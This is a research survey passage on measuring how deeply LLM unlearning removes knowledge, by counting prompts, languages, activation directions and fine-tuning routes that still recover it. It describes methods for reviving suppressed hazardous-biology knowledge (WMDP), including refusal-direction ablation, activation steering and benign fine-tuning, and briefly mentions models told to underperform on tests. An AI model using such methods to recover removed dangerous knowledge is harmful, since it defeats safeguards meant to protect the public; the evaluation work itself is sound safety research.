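# Counting independent pathways to a suppressed capability as a measure of unlearning depth

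## What unlearning is and what counts as a pathway

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if some chosen material had never been in its training data. Most recent work concerns large language models, which learn by predicting text from enormous collections and retain some of the contents, such as personal details, passages from copyrighted novels, and facts useful for making a biological weapon. Training a new model without the unwanted material would solve the problem, but it costs too much to repeat for every deletion request, so developers adjust the existing model. The adjusted model usually stops giving the unwanted answers, but it is hard to tell whether the knowledge is gone or only more difficult to reach. One way to find out might be to count the separate pathways by which someone can still recover it.

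### The reference model

*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) divides the training data into a forget set, whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, which is everything else. Ideally, unlearning would produce the same model as training from scratch on the retain set alone, so that model is the standard for complete removal.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, define the standard formally. Training involves chance, so it yields a distribution over possible models. L(Θ′) is the distribution of models produced by unlearning, and L(Θ_R) is the distribution produced by training only on the retain set. Unlearning is exact when the two are equal, and approximate when Dist(L(Θ′), L(Θ_R)) ≤ τ, where Dist is some measure of distance (between parameters or between behaviours) and τ is a tolerance. A model that meets this standard can still answer some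 questions about what the deleted data covered. If a dozen articles in the retain set cover the same event as a deleted news article, the retain-only model can describe the event, and so should the unlearned one.

A retain-only model is available for comparison only in some cases. *TOFU* (2024), a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues also use, makes the comparison practical. Researchers fine-tune an existing model on biographies of 200 fictitious authors, unlearn 1%, 5% or 10% of them, and compare the result with a model fine-tuned only on the remaining authors. When the knowledge comes from a model's original training, building a retain-only model means repeating that training on a corpus that provably excludes the concept. Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Geometry of Ignorance* that this is prohibitively expensive. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a widely used test of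 hazardous knowledge, consists of four-option multiple-choice questions. Without a retain-only model, researchers using its biology part, WMDP-Bio, have to treat the 25% expected from guessing as the score of a model that lacks the knowledge.

Yoon and colleagues argue that language model researchers use the word "unlearning" too loosely. They would reserve it for deleting a precisely specified forget set, with retraining as the baseline, and use other terms for other goals: "suppression" for lowering the probability of certain outputs, "editing" for overwriting one fact with another, and "refusal" for teaching the model to decline. They consider WMDP a measure of capability suppression because it doesn't correspond to a defined subset of the training data. In one of their examples, someone trains a model without permission on mathematical reasoning written by another company's system. If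 the model now refuses the exact problems in that data, it passes a test of forgetting, but it may still be better at mathematics because it trained on them.

Yoon and colleagues accept that nobody can retrain a frontier model just to check, and they ask authors to name the proxy they used or make a weaker claim. Much of the field still uses "unlearning" in the wide sense. But their demand is hard to avoid when counting pathways, because a count requires a zero point. If a model answers a third of the questions on some route, it may be drawing on leftover knowledge, or it may be doing no better than the retain-only model would.

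### Suppression

A capability is suppressed when it no longer shows in ordinary use but remains in the model. Small changes to the question are often enough to expose it. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Doshi and Stickland in which paraphrasing alone could raise scores on "unlearned" models tenfold. In *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) unlearned a set of facts using questions in Romanized Hindi, which uses the Latin alphabet. On one question, about the genre a fictitious author writes in, the model's probability for the correct answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001 in Romanized Hindi, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 in the native script. They conclude that the methods they tested suppress "syntactic routes rather than semantic pathways".

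Behaviours show the same pattern as facts. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) applied an unlearning method to an impolite model. One measure of how closely the model reproduced its reference answers fell from 0.219 to 0.042, but the model was still impolite, using different wording. Some evidence also comes from inside models. In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) summarise an experiment by Hong and co-workers in which unlearning by further training changed how strongly the final layers drew on stored information but not the information itself.

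### The methods in brief

This is unsurprising given how the common methods work. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by adjusting a model's parameters to raise, rather than lower, its prediction error on the forget set. Zhang and colleagues found that these adjustments do not weaken once an answer has gone, so the model soon starts producing gibberish. GradDiff (gradient difference) adds ordinary training on the retain set to preserve the model's general ability.

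Zhang and colleagues propose negative preference optimization (NPO), which minimises (2/β)·log(1 + r^β) for each forget-set answer. Here r is the model's probability for the answer divided by the original model's, and β is a setting. As r shrinks towards zero, so does the gradient, and they prove that the model drifts towards collapse exponentially more slowly than under gradient ascent. SimNPO, which Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Simplicity Prevails*, drops the comparison with the original model and adjusts for answer length instead. Another approach, one of the baselines in *TOFU*, trains the model to answer questions about the forget set with "I do not know the answer" or something similar.

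RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) pushes the model's internal representation of the targeted text towards a large, fixed random vector, while a second loss term keeps the representation of harmless text close to the original, as Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) describe in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. Their own technique, representation rerouting, turns the targeted representation until it is at right angles to the original model's. They designed it to interrupt harmful outputs of any kind.

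None of these training objectives uses the retain-only model. Each rewards a change in the model's answers or internal states on the forget-set texts, and the model can produce that change by blocking its usual path from those texts to the knowledge while keeping the knowledge.

### Activations, directions and ablation

At each of its layers, a language model represents every token (a word or piece of a word) as a list of numbers called activations, often several thousand of them. The list is a point in a space with one dimension per number, and a direction is a vector in that space. Some directions are associated with recognisable content. Peleg and colleagues describe an attack by Seyitoğlu and co-workers that revived suppressed knowledge. The attackers took the activations for a question about a concept, subtracted those for an anonymised version of the question, and added the difference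 back in while the unlearned model was running.

Ablation removes a direction or component from the computation to see what changes. For activations h and a direction v̂ of length 1, the operation is h ← h − (h·v̂)v̂. For example, if h = (2, 1) and v̂ = (0.6, 0.8), then h·v̂ = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, so the part of h along v̂ is 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). Subtracting it leaves (0.8, −0.6). The dot product of this remainder with v̂ is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so the activations passed to later layers have no component along v̂, and the component at right angles to v̂ is unchanged.

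*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) projects a direction out at all 80 layers of a model, because later layers can write the component back if it is removed at only one. As a control, removing a random direction changed the text of 42 of 50 answers in one half of the test and 44 of 50 in the other, but the behaviour under study persisted. Removing the real direction eliminated most instances of the behaviour, leaving 9 and 5 respectively. These remaining instances are a reason to look for more directions after finding one.

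### Routes and the numbers that describe them

If unlearning has only blocked a capability, it has blocked the pathways that the forget-set texts happened to use, and many others should still work. If the capability is gone, no pathway should restore performance beyond the level of the retain-only model. A pathway therefore counts as open when performance on it exceeds that level by more than a stated threshold. Residual access, the share of the original gap that survives unlearning, measures how open it is. However, a count of zero may reflect a poor search, and even a count of one may be enough for an attacker if that pathway is wide open.

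Researchers also use "route" and "pathway" to mean different things. Skow and colleagues use "route" for a pairing of question language and answer language, and also for a paraphrase. Their benchmark covers 174 combinations of language and script and 25 types of rewording. With such a list, researchers can count the open routes or report the share of tested routes that are open. The count depends on how finely the list is divided, since ten near-identical paraphrases add ten routes. The share is easier to compare between studies, though padding the list distorts it too.

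*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) treats a path as a chain of supporting facts. A model that no longer states that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings may still retain the fact that Arthur Weasley is the father of each, which implies that they are siblings. Chains are discrete, so researchers can count them, at least among the facts someone has thought to check.

Counting works less well for activation directions. If adding either of two directions brings the answer back, many blends of the two may also work, so it is better to count only independent directions, which gives a dimension. The same holds for a region of input space, meaning a set of prompts (or of the lists of numbers that encode them) that restore the capability. Its dimension is the number of independent ways to vary a working input without losing the answer.

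Peleg and colleagues use one quantity of this sort, the effective rank. They put the pairwise cosine similarities of a set of vectors of length 1 into a matrix and divide the sum of its diagonal by its largest eigenvalue. Three identical vectors give 3/3 = 1, and three mutually perpendicular ones give 3/1 = 3. In their framework, however, a high value is associated with ignorance of a concept. Questions about a familiar concept shift the activations in much the same direction, while questions about an invented one shift them in varied directions. A measure of dimension therefore can't be used to assess unlearning until one specifies which vectors it was computed from.

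*When the Same Musical Knowledge Forgets Differently* (2026) lists conditions for fairly comparing forgetting along two pathways, and most of them also apply to counting pathways of any kind. Both pathways must lead to the same piece of knowledge, the prompt must not give away the answer, and the experimenter must record how well each pathway worked before the forgetting began.

### Ways around the block and copies of the knowledge

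The number of open routes around a block is easy to confuse with the number of copies of the knowledge the model stores. Fifty phrasings might all retrieve a single copy, in which case one well-aimed change would close all fifty routes. Or the model might have learned a fact separately in two scripts, in which case two open routes lead to two copies, and each has to be removed separately. The Hindi result is consistent with either explanation.

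In *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), the researchers unlearn separately on original-script and transliterated text, then evaluate each resulting model on both. Transfer from one script to the other would be evidence of shared storage. A failure to transfer would be weaker evidence of separate storage, because a block can be specific to one script even when both scripts share the same storage. The Weasley chain does not lead to a stored copy of the target, since the model works out the answer from other facts.

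### What "depth" means

*GONE* (2026) calls unlearning shallow when the model merely refuses on the surface and deep when the underlying concept is gone, and tests for the difference by questioning the model on neighbouring facts. Dorna and colleagues call a metric "deeper" if it tests for more than a failed answer, for instance by reworking the prompt, so an unlearned model has to withstand paraphrase as well as the original question. In *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024), Wu, Yadav and colleagues count a fact as deeply unlearned only if it can no longer be inferred, by a given set of logical rules, from the facts that remain. If the fact is gone but can still be inferred, the unlearning is superficial. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) builds a benchmark for the same problem, in which knowledge removed under one form of question returns through related facts or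 several steps of inference. Lee and colleagues use depth in a more physical sense, for how far the change penetrates the model's internals, and their Unlearning Depth Score rates erasure across layers from 0 to 1.

These senses of depth can conflict. Suppose the forget set contains only the statement that Ron and Ginny are siblings. The retain-only model would still learn who each one's father is and could deduce that they are siblings. Under Yoon and colleagues' standard, correct unlearning leaves this deduction possible, but Wu and colleagues' standard counts that as a failure. For counting pathways, the useful sense of depth is how much unlearning changed the stored capability itself, rather than the ordinary ways of eliciting it. In that sense, a surviving deduction is evidence against the unlearning method only if the retain-only model could not make it.

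No published work appears to use the number of open routes as its main score, so the measure is a proposal that draws on related work. Skow and colleagues report the mean and the worst residual access, and the share of languages in which removal succeeded. Wang and colleagues come closest, because they find and count the chains that support each fact, but their effectiveness score is an average over those chains. A chain contributes 1 when the model now gets one of its facts wrong, and 0 when the model's confidence in the chain has not changed. A fact that keeps two of its four chains intact and a fact that keeps twenty of its forty can therefore both score 0.5, although the second has ten times as many open routes.

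## Deciding whether a route is open

To count open routes, researchers need a yes-or-no decision for each one, but many routes are only partly open. A paraphrase may bring the answer back weakly, or only for some facts. To decide, researchers measure how much of the capability survives on the route, set a threshold, and check that the surviving performance comes from the knowledge in question.

### Residual access

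Skow and colleagues, who built the 174-language benchmark, define residual access as

R = (pU − pO) / (pFT − pO).

Each p is the likelihood of the right answer on a given route, averaged over the facts tested. pU is for the unlearned model, pO for the retain-only model (the "oracle"), and pFT for the model trained on everything, before unlearning. To measure a likelihood, the experimenter gives the model the question followed by the correct answer, records the probability the model assigns to each answer token given the text before it, and adjusts for length. R is 0 if the unlearned model matches the retain-only one and 1 if unlearning changed nothing.

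Suppose the three likelihoods are 0.13, 0.05 and 0.85. Then R = (0.13 − 0.05)/(0.85 − 0.05) = 0.08/0.80 = 0.10, so a tenth of the original gap remains. Because of the length adjustment, a likelihood of 0.13 does not mean the model would write the answer 13% of the time. Skow and colleagues also have another model grade freely written answers.

The number of open routes depends heavily on the threshold. If six routes have residual access of 0.03, 0.07, 0.10, 0.18, 0.35 and 0.80, five are open at a threshold of 0.05, three at 0.10 and two at 0.20. Skow and colleagues report how many languages reach 90% removal, which amounts to a threshold of 0.10, but that figure is a convention. Random variation in training sets a lower limit on the threshold. A second retain-only model, trained with a different random seed, would give a slightly different pO, and a threshold smaller than that difference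 would mistake noise for residual knowledge. Above this limit, reporting the count at several thresholds is safest, because one method may beat another at 0.05 and lose to it at 0.20, in which case the count does not show which method unlearned more deeply.

R can also mislead when its denominator, pFT − pO, is small. If the original model barely had the knowledge on a route, with pFT = 0.06 and pO = 0.05, then a pU of 0.058 gives an R of 0.8, although the unlearned model is only 0.008 above the reference. Skow and colleagues therefore consider a route only if pFT is at least 0.10 and exceeds pO by at least 0.05. But an R of 0.10 still represents a likelihood difference of 0.08 in the first example and only 0.005 on a route that barely qualifies, so it would be sensible to require a minimum absolute difference as well.

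### Equal forgetting on the trained route

Running an unlearning method for longer usually makes the model forget more but also damages it more, so a method may close more routes only because it has broken the model. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* that comparing methods at an arbitrary moment is therefore misleading. They measure forgetting when a model's general utility has dropped to 95% of its starting value. *DUSK* (2025) similarly stops each method at the first epoch (pass through the data) in which the score on retained knowledge falls below 70. Both rules equalise the damage so that methods can be compared on how much they forget.

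When counting routes, it is better to compare methods after they have removed the same amount on the route they trained on. A difference on other routes then shows how far the removal spread. Skow and colleagues define progress in each language used for unlearning as (pFT − pt)/(pFT − pO), where pt is the likelihood at checkpoint t, a saved state of the model. This equals 1 − R, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. They use the first checkpoint at which mean progress is at least 0.95 and the lowest is at least 0.90. Progress of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.91 in three languages passes, but 0.99, 0.99 and 0.88 fails because the lowest value is under 0.90, even though the mean is above 0.95.

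At that checkpoint R is at most 0.10 in every trained language, so those routes are closed at a threshold of 0.10 and the count covers only routes that unlearning did not target. The rule sets no upper limit on removal, but taking the first eligible checkpoint keeps the overshoot small. Average removal on the trained route ranged from 97.2% for SimNPO to 100.2% for RMU. Methods matched this way can still differ in the damage they do, so that damage must be reported with the count.

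### Controls

Performance can rise after an intervention for reasons unrelated to stored knowledge. Ablating even a random direction can change a model's answers. The usual check is therefore to repeat the ablation with random directions and with a matched control, which is a direction built by the same procedure but without the content of interest. A gain is evidence that the route is open only if it exceeds the gains from these controls.

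Some inputs can force an answer out of a model that never learned it. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examines soft tokens, which are lists of numbers that an attacker appends to the prompt in place of words and optimises until the model produces a chosen text. On *TOFU*'s fictitious authors, the attack needed an average of 3.06 to 3.40 soft tokens per answer for the unlearned versions of Llama 2, 2.95 for the version trained on the biographies, and 3.07 for the base model, which had never seen them. No pair of models differed significantly. That alone is weak evidence, since the standard deviations were as large as the averages, but the same attack could also force out 150 random characters with one soft token and more than 400 with ten. The attacker must know the target text in advance, and the optimisation in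 effect writes it into the input.

Residual access handles this case correctly if all three likelihoods are measured under the same intervention. A forcing input raises pO almost to pFT, so the denominator falls close to zero and the route no longer qualifies as open. If the experimenter attacks only the unlearned model and takes pO from ordinary questions, the same route appears fully open.

Optimising an input on one set of questions and testing it on another stops it from carrying the answers, but other artefacts can remain. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch after filtering out text related to biological threats. They optimised perturbations to the models' activations on 32 separate questions. The attack was surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions, even though the filtered models had never learned the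 material. It failed when the models had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack had taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice tests.

Testing general ability before and after the intervention helps avoid mistaking a general repair for an open route. Some unlearned models are so damaged that they fail at everything, and an intervention that repairs them will also raise the score on the forgotten subject.

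### Six unlearned versions of Llama 3

A 2026 study applied several of these controls to six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Four were made with RMU, NPO, GradDiff and IDK-AP, the last of which trains the model to say that it does not know. The other two combined RMU and NPO with ILU, which is meant to make unlearning withstand later fine-tuning. The original model scored 73.2% on WMDP-Bio. The researcher tried three ways to bring the knowledge back.

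The first probe tested whether the models were merely refusing. In many chat models a single direction controls refusal, so ablating it should release any knowledge hidden behind a refusal. Only the ILU-RMU model yielded a clean direction, and ablating it cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 0%. The model's WMDP-Bio score did not recover, and the 95% confidence interval excluded a gain of more than 1.4 percentage points. The test was not valid for the other five models. Ablation only partly reduced refusals in the RMU model, the IDK-AP model had already stopped refusing, and the remaining three produced text too garbled to judge.

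For the second probe, the researcher computed the average difference between the original and unlearned models' activations on forget-set prompts, and ablated that direction. For the third, the researcher fine-tuned each unlearned model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with no biology. The table gives accuracies in per cent. The two figures for MMLU, a general test covering 57 subjects, are from before and after the fine-tuning.

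| Method | WMDP-Bio after unlearning | Best after ablation | After maths fine-tuning | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1 | 53.9 | 69.5 | 62.5, 59.2 |
| ILU-RMU | 34.0 | 57.9 | 57.8 | 65.3, 59.4 |
| NPO | 26.8 | 56.4 | 49.3 | 54.6, 52.8 |
| NPO-ILU | 27.2 | no confirmed gain | 44.3 | 54.7, 57.1 |
| IDK-AP | 35.2 | 42.1 | 40.4 | 47.3, 41.1 |
| GradDiff | 26.4 | no confirmed gain | 54.1 | 24.9, 54.7 |

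Ablation recovered 57% of the lost accuracy for RMU, 61% for ILU-RMU, 64% for NPO and 19% for IDK-AP. MMLU scores stayed flat, and neither random nor matched control directions produced a significant recovery. This is good evidence that the gains were specific to the chosen direction. However, the researcher tried 16 combinations of layer and averaging method for each of the four methods other than RMU and ILU-RMU, and the best of 16 will look somewhat better than a typical one.

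Fine-tuning raised all six WMDP-Bio scores, but the GradDiff result is hard to interpret. That model's MMLU score also rose, from 24.9%, about what guessing would give, to 54.7%. Its 27.7-point gain in biology may therefore be part of a general recovery. The model could also have kept some of the biology, so whether the route is open remains undecided for GradDiff. In the RMU model, by contrast, biology rose by 41.4 points while MMLU fell by 3.3.

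The starting scores also show why equal forgetting matters. If we use 25% as the retain-only level and accuracy in place of likelihood, the ILU-RMU and IDK-AP models had residual access of about 0.19 and 0.21 before any probe. At a threshold of 0.10, asking the question in its ordinary form was already an open route for both models.

A model can choose the correct option out of four without knowing the answer, so the researcher also had the models explain their answers. In a sample of questions where ablation had changed the answer, only 40% of the RMU model's explanations and 47% of the ILU-RMU model's supported the correct option. The others contradicted it, made no sense or gave it no support. But on questions these two models had answered correctly all along, the figures were only 63% and 60%. Much of the incoherence therefore came from the unlearning rather than the recovery. The NPO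 model wrote incoherent text whatever the input, which makes its 64% recovery doubtful.

These samples were small. The percentages are all consistent with 30 answers per group, which is too few to distinguish 47% from 60% with any confidence. An even smaller check after the fine-tuning showed a similar pattern, but the grader knew which condition each answer came from. Even if the finding holds, it does not close the RMU route. If only 40% of the route's 25.9-point gain were genuine, about 10 points would remain, roughly a fifth of the distance between guessing and the original score.

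### When no retain-only model exists

For knowledge from a model's original training, pO is usually unknown, and the 25% guessing rate used in its place on WMDP-Bio is probably too low. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer, which requires no knowledge of biology, scores 46%.

The choice of floor changes how many routes count as open. If 25% is treated as zero access, residual access after ablation is 0.60 for the RMU model, 0.68 for ILU-RMU, 0.65 for NPO and 0.35 for IDK-AP. If 46% is treated as zero, the values fall to 0.29 for RMU, 0.44 for ILU-RMU and 0.38 for NPO, and IDK-AP falls below zero. At a threshold of 0.30, all four models have an open route with the 25% floor, but only ILU-RMU and NPO do with the 46% floor.

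The forget set may also cover only part of the knowledge tested. *SHRED* (2026) checked whether any long keyword from each correct answer appeared in WMDP's forget texts. At least one appeared for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, and many of the matches were coincidental. A model retrained without those texts could therefore score above 25%, and the excess would not mean that unlearning had failed.

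Better questions solve part of the problem. O'Brien and colleagues offer two sets. The first has 868 questions, which remained after they removed every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. The second has 1,076 questions, and the model rates each answer separately. Their filtered models, which score at chance on the second set, can also stand in for the missing reference if they go through the same interventions. The match is rough, because even their unfiltered model scored only about 50% on WMDP-Bio, compared with 73.2% for Llama 3.

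*MUSE* (2024), another unlearning benchmark, compares a model's behaviour on the forget set with its behaviour on similar texts that were not in its training data. The same comparison could be used to estimate pO if the facts in those texts are as hard to guess as those in the forget set. If none of these methods is available, a researcher can report the count under both a low and a high floor and describe the result as recovery above chance, since showing residual access in the strict sense requires a retain-only model.

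### Scores below the retain-only level

A lower score is a sign of stronger unlearning only down to the level of the retain-only model. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026), for example, treats lower WMDP accuracy as a sign of stronger unlearning without that limit. Below the retain-only level, R is negative, and the unlearned model gives the right answer less probability than a model that was never trained on the material. Either the unlearned model still detects the topic and suppresses the answer, or it is broken.

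On a four-option multiple-choice test, someone who does not know the answers scores about 25%. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) explains that scoring significantly lower requires recognising the right option and avoiding it. But a score near 25% does not show that a model lacks the knowledge, because a model that always picks the same letter scores near 25% whatever it knows. In the paper's experiments, small models told to underperform favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding correct answers.

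*Leak@k* (2025) illustrates the second possibility. When offered a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", an NPO model chose it on 94.2% of WMDP-Bio questions, compared with 12.4% for the original model. Its free responses included placeholder symbols and frequent gibberish. *Leak@k* treats these results as evidence of effective removal, but a model in that state would fail the test whether or not it still had the knowledge.

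Abnormal behaviour also reveals which material someone tried to remove. *MUSE*'s privacy score is near zero for good unlearning and strongly positive when a model's error on the forget set is abnormally high. *GROM* (2026) reports scores above 100 for NPO and GradDiff on *MUSE*'s news articles. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026) found in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* that GradDiff and RMU forget thoroughly, but that an outsider can tell from the resulting models' outputs which material was unlearned.

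Negative values can also hide open routes in an average. When Skow and colleagues asked and scored questions in languages other than the one used for unlearning, GradDiff's mean removal was 110.5%, or an average R of about −0.1, but an average of 26.2% of the original access remained in the worst language. A route with an R far below zero should therefore count as undecided until its written answers and a general ability test show whether the model is avoiding the topic or has stopped working.

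## Counting open routes across wordings and languages

The easiest routes to count are different ways of asking for the same fact. Researchers can list the wordings and languages in advance, measure residual access through each, and count those where access exceeds the threshold. The longest such list is the Cross-Lingual Unlearning Tensor, a 174-language benchmark built by Skow and colleagues. It treats asking in Swahili for an English answer as a separate route from asking in Swahili for a Swahili answer.

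The 174 entries are language-script pairs, so one language written in two scripts counts twice. They span 18 scripts, and 101 of them are for languages with little training text. Skow and colleagues fine-tuned three small multilingual models (Tiny Aya, Qwen3 and Llama 3.2) on sets of facts, usually in one language at a time. They trained a matching retain-only model for each fine-tuned model, then produced 287 unlearned checkpoints. Of these, 243 come from applying SimNPO, GradDiff and RMU to each of 81 models that had learned the facts in a single language.

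A fact learned in one language transfers unevenly to others. Fine-tuning raised the likelihood of the right answer by 0.82 on average in the training language, by 0.47 when only the question was in another language, and by 0.09 when both the question and answer were. The table shows what remained after unlearning in the training language. Its figures are percentages, and "other languages" means the question and answer are both in the same other language.

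| Method | Removed on the trained route | Mean removed in other languages | Other languages at least 90% removed | Access left in the worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 97.2 | 81.8 | 30.0 | 49.2 |
| GradDiff | 99.7 | 110.5 | 71.1 | 26.2 |
| RMU | 100.2 | 63.5 | 18.0 | 75.4 |

### Turning the shares into counts

At a threshold of 0.10, a language is open if it keeps more than 10% of its access to the facts after unlearning. RMU leaves 82% of languages open. That percentage applies only to languages that had enough access after fine-tuning to qualify, which on average were 53.5% of the 173 other languages, or about 93. RMU therefore leaves about 76 routes open, SimNPO 65 and GradDiff 27. Applying the 82% to all 173 languages would give 142 routes for RMU, an overcount because many of those languages never gave access to the facts.

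These figures are estimates because the number of eligible languages varies between checkpoints, from 36 to 117 in one analysis by Skow and colleagues. It also varies between models. About 113 languages qualify for Tiny Aya and for Qwen, but only 51 for Llama. If RMU left 82% of eligible languages open in every model, Tiny Aya would have 93 open routes and Llama 42. Llama's count would be lower because it is weaker in other languages, not because it had unlearned more deeply. A count of open routes is therefore hard to interpret without the number that were open before unlearning.

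### Count, mean and worst case

RMU has the most open routes of the three methods, and on average more than a third of the original access remains in other languages. It would rank first if tested only in the trained language, with 100.2% removed.

GradDiff has the fewest open routes, but the 90% criterion also counts a language as a success if GradDiff pushed it below the retain-only level. In 12 of 70 GradDiff checkpoints, every eligible language was at or below the retain-only level, which never happened with SimNPO or RMU. So 27 of GradDiff's routes are known to be open, and the other 66 are a mix of closed and undecided.

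The worst-case value doesn't show how many routes are open or how easy they are to find. Russian was the worst language in 27 of the 70 RMU checkpoints, so it would be a good first choice for an attacker, but no language was the worst in more than five of the SimNPO checkpoints. The worst-case value also tends to rise as researchers test more languages, so it is a poor basis for comparing a study of 10 languages with one of 173.

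The number of open routes, the mean residual access and the worst case can diverge widely, as in two hypothetical models. Suppose the first has residual access of 0.75 in one language and 0.02 in 92 others. It has one open route, a mean of 0.03 and a worst case of 0.75. The second has residual access of 0.12 in all 93 languages, so it has 93 open routes, and its mean and worst case are both 0.12. The first model is more dangerous to someone whose secret is in it, even though it has less left to remove.

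Each language's figure is an average over facts, so residual access of 0.10 could mean that every fact is slightly accessible or that one in ten is fully accessible. *Knowledge Beyond Language* (2026) addresses a related problem with a score for knowledge that is inaccessible in one language but persists in another.

### Blocking a form or removing the content

The clearest evidence that unlearning can block a particular wording comes from Hindi. Unlearning one fact with questions in Romanized Hindi barely affected the same question in the native script. Skow and colleagues repeated the comparison on 318 facts in 16 training runs, keeping the answers in native script throughout. When the unlearning and test questions used the same script, the log-likelihood of the right answer fell by 6.05 more with SimNPO, and 8.26 more with RMU, than when the scripts differed. On a natural-log scale, 6.05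 corresponds to a factor of about 420 in likelihood. Every run lasted 100 updates instead of stopping at an equal level of forgetting, so part of that gap may come from pushing the likelihood in the matched script far below the retain-only level.

The two scripts spell the same words, but the model receives different tokens. A block on the content should cover both scripts, so the result suggests that these methods respond largely to the tokens. Alternatively, the model may store the facts separately for each script, and *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) reports some evidence for this. Its method finds and subtracts the part of a model's weights associated with the facts. Subtracting the part that several languages share caused forgetting in all of them, while subtracting the part specific to one language mainly affected that language. The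 model therefore seems to store some of each fact in a form the languages share and some separately for each language.

The phrasing within an answer matters too. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) separates an answer's stock phrasing, such as "The full name of the author is", from the keywords that carry the fact. As unlearning proceeded, the model's error rose more on the stock phrasing than on the keywords. When residual access is computed from the likelihood of the whole answer, losing the stock phrasing looks like losing the fact, so scoring only the keywords would be safer.

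Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, unlearned facts about 200 famous people from Llama 3 and tested the model with four question formats: direct questions, fill-in-the-blank, multiple choice, and questions it had to answer one character at a time. Training the model to refuse direct questions cut the probability of the right answer by 58% on direct questions, 34% on fill-in-the-blank and under 6% on multiple choice. Gradient ascent on ordinary text cut it by 42% on direct questions but by only 15% when the model had to spell out the same answers. Ye and colleagues attribute these gaps to training that suppressed the answer's tokens but not the letter "A" or the single characters that can also express the answer.

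The percentages are not quite comparable across formats, because a model can guess correctly on multiple choice. With the 25% expected from guessing as the floor, residual access on multiple choice is 0.91 after refusal training and 0.69 after gradient ascent. Both are high, so guessing alone does not explain the difference between formats.

Ye and colleagues propose targeting the concept itself. Their method, ROCR (rank-one concept redirection), records the activations that a name such as "Stephen King" produces in one layer, then edits that layer's weights so that the name leads to the internal representation of someone else, such as Donald Trump. The layer's response to ordinary text stays nearly unchanged. On Llama 3, ROCR reduced the probability of the right answer by 71% on direct questions, 60% on fill-in-the-blank, 25% on multiple choice and 29% on spelled-out answers. It outperforms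 the older methods on every format, but its effect still depends heavily on the format. With a threshold of 0.20 and a floor of zero for every format except multiple choice, all four formats remain open for ROCR and for the four methods it was meant to improve on, so the five methods have the same count and differ only in how much access they leave.

Rewording a question within one format seems to matter less. Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, taught Llama 3.1 facts in ten languages and tested six unlearning methods with one familiar and three unseen wordings of each question. Average scores on the unseen wordings ranged from 3.7 percentage points below to 1.6 points above those on the familiar one, so rewording rarely brought a fact back. However, when the aim was to forget in every language, all six methods pushed the average score below that of a model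 retrained without the facts. Leaks may be easier to find in models whose scores fall only to that level.

*Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) reports conflicting results. Its unlearned models made many errors on the questions used for unlearning but far fewer on differently phrased questions about the same claims. The differently phrased questions included true/false, multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank formats, whereas Shao and colleagues' rewordings all ask for the same short answer. That difference may explain much of the disagreement.

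The Tensor's 25 paraphrase types, one of which leaves the wording unchanged, give a ranking instead of a count. After unlearning with SimNPO, the right answer was most accessible when questions were rephrased with a different modal verb, a type that beat others in 67.6% of comparisons. But it had won 77.7% before unlearning, so this wording already made the answer easier to reach. Moving information into a subordinate clause is a better candidate for a gap in the unlearning, because its share of wins rose from 54.5% to 58.8%.

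### The denominator problem

Splitting a language into dialects inflates a count in the same way as adding near-identical paraphrases. Suppose a test covers ten languages and three are open. If the researcher lists one of the open languages as four dialects, and all four are open, the count becomes six of 13. The count doubles and the share rises from 30% to 46%, although the model is the same. This could affect counts made with the Tensor, which lists North Levantine, Moroccan and Ta'izzi-Adeni Arabic separately, and also separates Simplified from Traditional Chinese.

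Paraphrases can inflate the count even more easily. Shao and colleagues' four wordings in ten languages could count as 40 routes, but the wordings behave so similarly that ten is more accurate. A list of paraphrase types can also overstate how many routes were available for each question. Skow and colleagues used 25 types, but many did not suit a given question, so they generated 52,916 paraphrases of 4,000 questions, or about 13 each. Dividing the number of open routes by 25 would count the missing paraphrases as closed routes.

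*Cascade* (2026) partly remedies this by averaging scores within each type of prompt before averaging across types. It tests each fact with 11 prompts: the original question, one paraphrase, and three templates each for indirect questions, partial clues and explicit requests to extract the answer. A plain average over all 11 would give the last three types a combined 82% of the weight. Averaging within types first gives them 60%, and adding a fourth template to one type does not increase that type's weight.

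One way to count routes is to group near-identical forms and count each group once. Someone still has to choose the groups, and the same block may cover two groups that look different. It is better to group forms by experiment, treating two as one route if closing one always closes the other. Until such a test is available, the number of open forms is best read as an upper limit on the number of separate routes among those tested.

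### How languages overlap

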